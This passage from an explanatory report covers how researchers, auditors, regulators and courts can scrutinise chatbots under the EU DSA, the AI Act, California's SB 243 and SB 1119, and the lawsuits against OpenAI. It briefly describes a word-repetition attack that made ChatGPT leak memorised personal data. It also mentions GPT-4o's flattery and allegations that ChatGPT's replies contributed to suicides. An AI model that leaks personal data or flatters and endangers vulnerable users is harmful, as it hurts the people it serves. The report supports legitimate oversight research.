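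An attacker could claim to be a researcher. This is a small problem for the legal promise, because a court or company would be judging conduct that had already happened, and someone who sold a working attack would not qualify. Account suspensions are harder to handle, because the company has to decide while the suspicious requests are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting an independent body, such as a university, vouch for researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal.

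Researchers in the United States also asked for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office declined to recommend one in October 2024, partly because it thought the main obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms.

### What happens to a report

A researcher who finds a fault has to get someone to fix it. In July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever sometimes made it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They informed OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, after the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for a fix. This deadline lets researchers publish even if the company does nothing.

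Many chatbot faults don't fit companies' schemes for reporting software bugs. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it paid for security holes but excluded the content of the model's replies, which people were to report through a separate form. A harmful answer often has no single line of code to repair, and it may not recur when an employee tries the same question. A report should therefore state the model's name, the settings, the date, how many times the researcher asked the question and how often the fault appeared.

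Someone who reports a fault to a model provider usually depends on that company for news of the outcome. The company may fix the fault, reject the report or leave it unanswered, and other users seldom find out which. The same fault may also exist in other companies' models, whose developers never see the report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting faults and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company affected. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database already make some failures visible, but companies don't have to respond to the entries.

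The researcher can check a claimed repair without anyone's permission, if the account still works. Suppose the fault appeared in 20% of replies before the repair. If nothing had changed, 30 clean replies in a row would have only about a 0.1% chance (0.8³⁰), so that result would be strong evidence of a change. The researcher should then reword the question and ask again. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues warned that a company can block one way of triggering a fault without fixing the fault. In their case, a filter that stopped ChatGPT from repeating words would not have removed the memorised text from the model.

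## What the law lets each party demand

A company can turn an evaluator away or ignore a researcher's report, but it must obey statutes and court orders. Europeans can already demand copies of their own chats under the GDPR, and customers can sue over a wrong answer, as Jake Moffatt did. Newer laws require companies to disclose how the chatbot works, but most of that information goes to regulators, auditors or business customers rather than to users.

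### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. On 31 August 2026, the Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first chatbot to be designated, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold.

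OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. At least once a year, it must assess how ChatGPT could spread illegal content, harm minors, damage users' physical or mental health, or affect elections, among other "systemic risks". It must then take steps to reduce those risks.

OpenAI must also pay for an independent audit every year. Article 37 of the DSA entitles the auditor to all relevant data, access to the company's premises and answers to questions. The auditor can't have done other work for the company on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. The company has to send the risk assessment and the audit report to the Commission, and publish both within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential material from the public versions.

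The first platforms that the Commission designated took on these duties in August 2023, and their first audits became public in late November 2024. At the same pace, ChatGPT's first audit would become public around April 2028.

Researchers can ask for data that OpenAI does not publish. Under Article 40, a researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the company is established, which for OpenAI is Ireland. The researcher has to be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, OpenAI has to provide the data. It can object that this would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it then has to propose another way to give access. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives the example of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that is using this right to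 study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. A researcher could similarly ask OpenAI how long parental alerts usually take.

Researchers without this approval can demand only data that is already public on ChatGPT's interface. Such data is much less useful for a chatbot than for a social network, because almost all chatbot conversations are private. OpenAI must also publish a searchable record of its ads in the EU, showing who paid for each one, when it ran and how many people saw it. Outsiders could use this record to study ChatGPT's advertisers without opening test accounts, but it would not show which conversations the ads appeared beside.

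### How much of ChatGPT the designation covers

The figure of 159.1 million users is for ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations never search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate the functions. Its designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not private messaging. A similar reading of the ChatGPT decision would leave out conversations that don't search the web.

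Vermeulen and Lemoine argue for a broader reading, because the DSA requires a company to assess its service's "related systems" too, and the chat function may be one. They work for an agency that advises on such laws, and they had explored how the Commission could designate ChatGPT three years earlier, so they are not neutral. But a narrow reading would be hard to apply. ChatGPT can automatically search for some answers and not others, so the same question from a distressed teenager might fall under the DSA one day and outside it the next. The broader reading avoids this, although OpenAI could reasonably cite the Snapchat precedent against it.

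The answer determines whether an auditor has to examine features such as parental alerts and emotional routing, which mostly concern chat. Even on the broadest reading, the designation does not help people who use Claude or an airline's assistant.

### Providers and deployers in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own definitions of "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity.

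An airline that builds an assistant on a rented model and offers it under the airline's name is probably the legal provider of the assistant. The company that made the model is the legal provider of the model. If the airline instead uses a finished chatbot that a software firm sells under the firm's own name, the firm is the provider and the airline is a deployer. In both cases, the passenger is neither a provider nor a deployer.

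The model company must give up-to-date documentation to businesses that build on its model, so that they understand what the model can and can't do. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025 and will apply to older ones from 2 August 2027. The documentation must include the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and input formats. It doesn't have to include the model company's hidden instructions or a record of which version answered a particular request, so the airline would still have to negotiate for those.

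The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as judging whether someone is creditworthy or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions for using it, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially changes one, or adapts an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

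A bank that starts using a general chatbot to score loan applicants becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system, even if it has not changed the software. The original provider normally has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information. It does not have to if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of service could leave the bank without the documents it needs to meet its new legal duties.

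### What Europeans may ask a chatbot's owner

Amendments to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They postponed the main high-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that they rolled back nothing already in force.

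The delay does not affect the rule that matters most to ordinary users. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The law firm COBALT and the Slovenian regulator AKOS both list this among the rules the amendments left in place. The user must get the notice by the start of the first interaction. A label such as "virtual assistant" could be enough, but the airline's passenger would not learn from it which model replied or what instructions it had.

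A person can demand an explanation if a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. A bank that refused someone a loan, for example, would have to explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. This right probably has little practical effect before December 2027, when the rules that define high-risk systems start to apply. Anyone can also complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act, but that does not entitle them to see the authority's findings.

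### California's two chatbot laws

California regulates *companion chatbots*, systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. The definition excludes customer service bots, so these laws don't help the airline's passenger.

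The first law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. The "operator", whoever makes the chatbot available in California, must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The operator must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and publish the details. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

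Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second law, SB 1119 (known as Adam's Law), on 10 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. The operator keeps the assessment but publishes a "child safety policy", which describes in general terms how the chatbot is designed to prevent harm.

The law does not guarantee that a parent will hear about a crisis. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it can either notify a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must also keep the relevant chats for at least three years, so they would not be routinely deleted before a family could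 ask for them.

When Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, it will repeal SB 243's special rules for children, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. Most of the replacement rules start six months later. Unless the legislature changes this, neither the old rules nor most of the new ones will apply in the first half of 2027, although SB 243's general rule on suicide and self-harm will remain.

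### Who reads a child safety audit

Adam's Law requires large operators to have an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. An operator that launches its first chatbot after the 2029 deadline needs an audit before the launch. The statute, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives the auditor access to all documentation "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The statute does not expressly mention the model's weights, interviews with staff or a sample of real conversations. The operator can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking.

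The auditor's report describes the company's safety practices, the tests of those practices and any material failures to follow the law. It then reaches different readers in different forms:

| Reader | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The full report | When the auditor finishes |
| Attorney General | A summary written by the operator | Within 30 business days |
| Attorney General, with cause | The full report, with redactions for trade secrets and privacy | Within 30 business days of asking |
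| Public | A high-level summary on the operator's website | Within 90 days |

Parents therefore depend on a company's summary of an audit of that company. A senior officer must attest that the Attorney General's summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. If the Attorney General obtains the full report, that copy is confidential, though the state can use it to enforce the law.

Earlier versions of the bill required more disclosure. Under one, auditors would have sent full reports to the Attorney General, who would have published an annual report about them (CalMatters, 2026). The final law contains neither requirement, though GovBuddy's summary of the bill still mentions the annual report. Another version, in the California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, included a process for qualified researchers to see anonymised audit data, but the final law omits that too.

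The statute contains two versions of its audit section, and the second applies if another law, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026, and ordinary California bills take effect the following January, so the second version should apply. It drops the requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. It also drops the detailed rules on independence, because AB 1405 sets its own for auditors who join a new state register.

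That register does not have to open until 1 January 2029, which is also the deadline for the first audits. A company that finishes its audit in 2028 might be able to use an auditor that is not yet subject to any of the detailed rules.

The operator also decides whether a substantial change to its chatbot needs an extra audit, because one is required only if the operator's own risk assessment finds an increased risk to children. An operator that missed a problem like GPT-4o's flattery in its assessment would not have to bring in an auditor.

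### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam's Law shares its name with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology that could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. They also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety tests of GPT-4o to release it sooner. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

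Adam's parents found his conversations on his phone, which gave them more evidence than many families would have. But they can't learn from a transcript why OpenAI set a filter as it did, or how long it planned to test a model. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and sworn testimony from the other, a process called *discovery*. The Raines' lawyers can ask for test schedules, internal messages about the filters and the scores OpenAI's systems gave Adam's messages, and they can question the engineers under oath. If OpenAI refuses, a judge can order it to comply. Outside tests, chatbot settings and data downloads would not provide this evidence.

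A family that sues to see a company's records may have to disclose details of its own private life in discovery. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked Adam's family for a list of people who attended his memorial service.

Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a judge grouped the case with 12 similar lawsuits at the end of January, partly to deal with shared discovery. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that lawyers expected the number to reach at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years. A new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the families' team of lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December, the group had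 grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The allegations remain unproven.

State governments can use the same process. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The suits are separate but share lawyers and long identical passages. A state can afford a long case more easily than a family can, and it can ask how a company treats its users in general.

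### From the lawyers to the public

Documents that a company hands over in discovery usually go only to the other side, which may have to keep them confidential. If the parties settle, the public may never see them. But a judge can make documents public if the parties have filed them with the court, as a ruling of 3 December 2026 shows.

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and the shooter opened another. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI and Sam Altman asked the federal court to keep the shooter's chats sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of them released on 8 December. Passages with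 operational guidance on weapons or explosives will stay sealed for now.

OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages. The judge found the reference to the province's privacy law too vague, and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT.

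Other judges don't have to follow this decision, and the shooter's death and earlier press reports about the chats make the case unusual. But it shows that a court can reject a company's case for secrecy even when the company cites a user's privacy. If a court decides that a user's chats matter to a case, strangers may eventually read them, and the user may not be there to object.

### Secrecy, cost and age checks

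Both the DSA and Adam's Law let the company choose and pay its auditor, so auditors have the same reason to be lenient as the evaluators that AI companies invite in. AB 1405 addresses this with a public register, a way to report misconduct, and a ban on auditors seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have also banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards, which was better protection because an auditor can be influenced just as easily by the prospect of a job offer a month after the report. Having the regulator assign the auditor would remove most of the problem, but neither the EU nor California does this.

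Publication is a partial substitute, because outsiders can criticise a weak audit if they can read it. California's legislature said it made the reports confidential to protect companies' proprietary information. That is a good reason to remove trade secrets, but the DSA lets companies redact them and still requires them to publish the rest. Defenders of California's approach could answer that auditors write more frankly for a small audience, but an auditor could write a confidential report for the regulator and a separate summary for the public. That would be better than leaving the summary to the company.

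Until 2032, the audit rule applies only to operators with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The main argument for exempting smaller companies is cost. The legislature considered one estimate that over 100 companion chatbot apps were in use worldwide, and most of their makers probably earn far less than $500 million a year. The exemption would almost certainly have covered Character.AI, judging by the price bid for its app in bankruptcy. A small company can do as much harm to each user as a large one, so requiring a cheaper audit would have been better than requiring none. Small operators still have to assess risks and follow the other rules for children.

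The age checks create a conflict between safety and privacy. Operators can rely on a signal from the user's phone that gives only an age range, such as 13 to 15. When there is no such signal, as in many web browsers, California's proposed rules would allow facial analysis, identity documents, or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor and reveal nothing else. Asking for a date of birth would not be enough. An operator can avoid checking ages if it gives every user the protections for children, but these include a one-hour limit on continuous use and no lasting memory by default. Few companies will want to impose those limits on paying adults, so many adults will have to prove their age. The cryptographic option addresses most of the privacy concern, provided companies offer it.

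Industry opinion on Adam's Law changed as the bill was amended. In April 2026, a business coalition said in CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) that it opposed the bill unless it was amended. By August, OpenAI had told the governor in *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) that it strongly supported the bill. By then, the bill no longer included the annual public report or a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk to minors.

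That lost duty resembles one proposed in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026), which compares SB 243 with laws in New York and Australia and with OpenAI's own policies. The paper argues that rules about specific harms leave companies with too much power over users, and that companies should owe users a broad duty of care. Companies can't be sure in advance what will satisfy a broad duty, but a company that follows a detailed list can meet every item and still release a dangerous product. A broad duty would also give a family's lawyers grounds to demand evidence about risks that no list had anticipated.

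### Who must disclose what, and from when

| Source of the duty | Who must disclose | To whom | What | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA: risks and audits | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Commission; the public, with redactions | Risk assessment and yearly audit | Duties from January 2027; first public audit around April 2028 |
| DSA: research | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Approved researchers | Data needed to study systemic risks | January 2027 |
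| DSA: advertising | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Everyone | Each ad, who paid for it and how many people saw it | January 2027 |
| AI Act: notice | Legal provider of the chatbot | Users | That they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: model documents | Company that made the model | Businesses that build on it | Abilities, limits and technical details | 2 August 2025; older models from 2 August 2027 |
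| AI Act: high-risk decisions | Deployer | The person affected | The AI's role in the decision | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators | Users and the public | AI notice and suicide prevention procedure | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 243: yearly report | Companion chatbot operators | The state, which publishes the data | Number of crisis referrals | 1 July 2027 |
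| SB 1119: safety policy | Operators that admit children | Everyone | General description of protections | 1 July 2027 |
| SB 1119: audit | Operators that admit children and have at least $500 million in revenue | Attorney General; the public | Summaries; the full report only to the Attorney General, with cause | First audit by 1 January 2029 |
| Lawsuit | Each side | The other side; the public if the judge allows it | Records and testimony relevant to the case | During the case |
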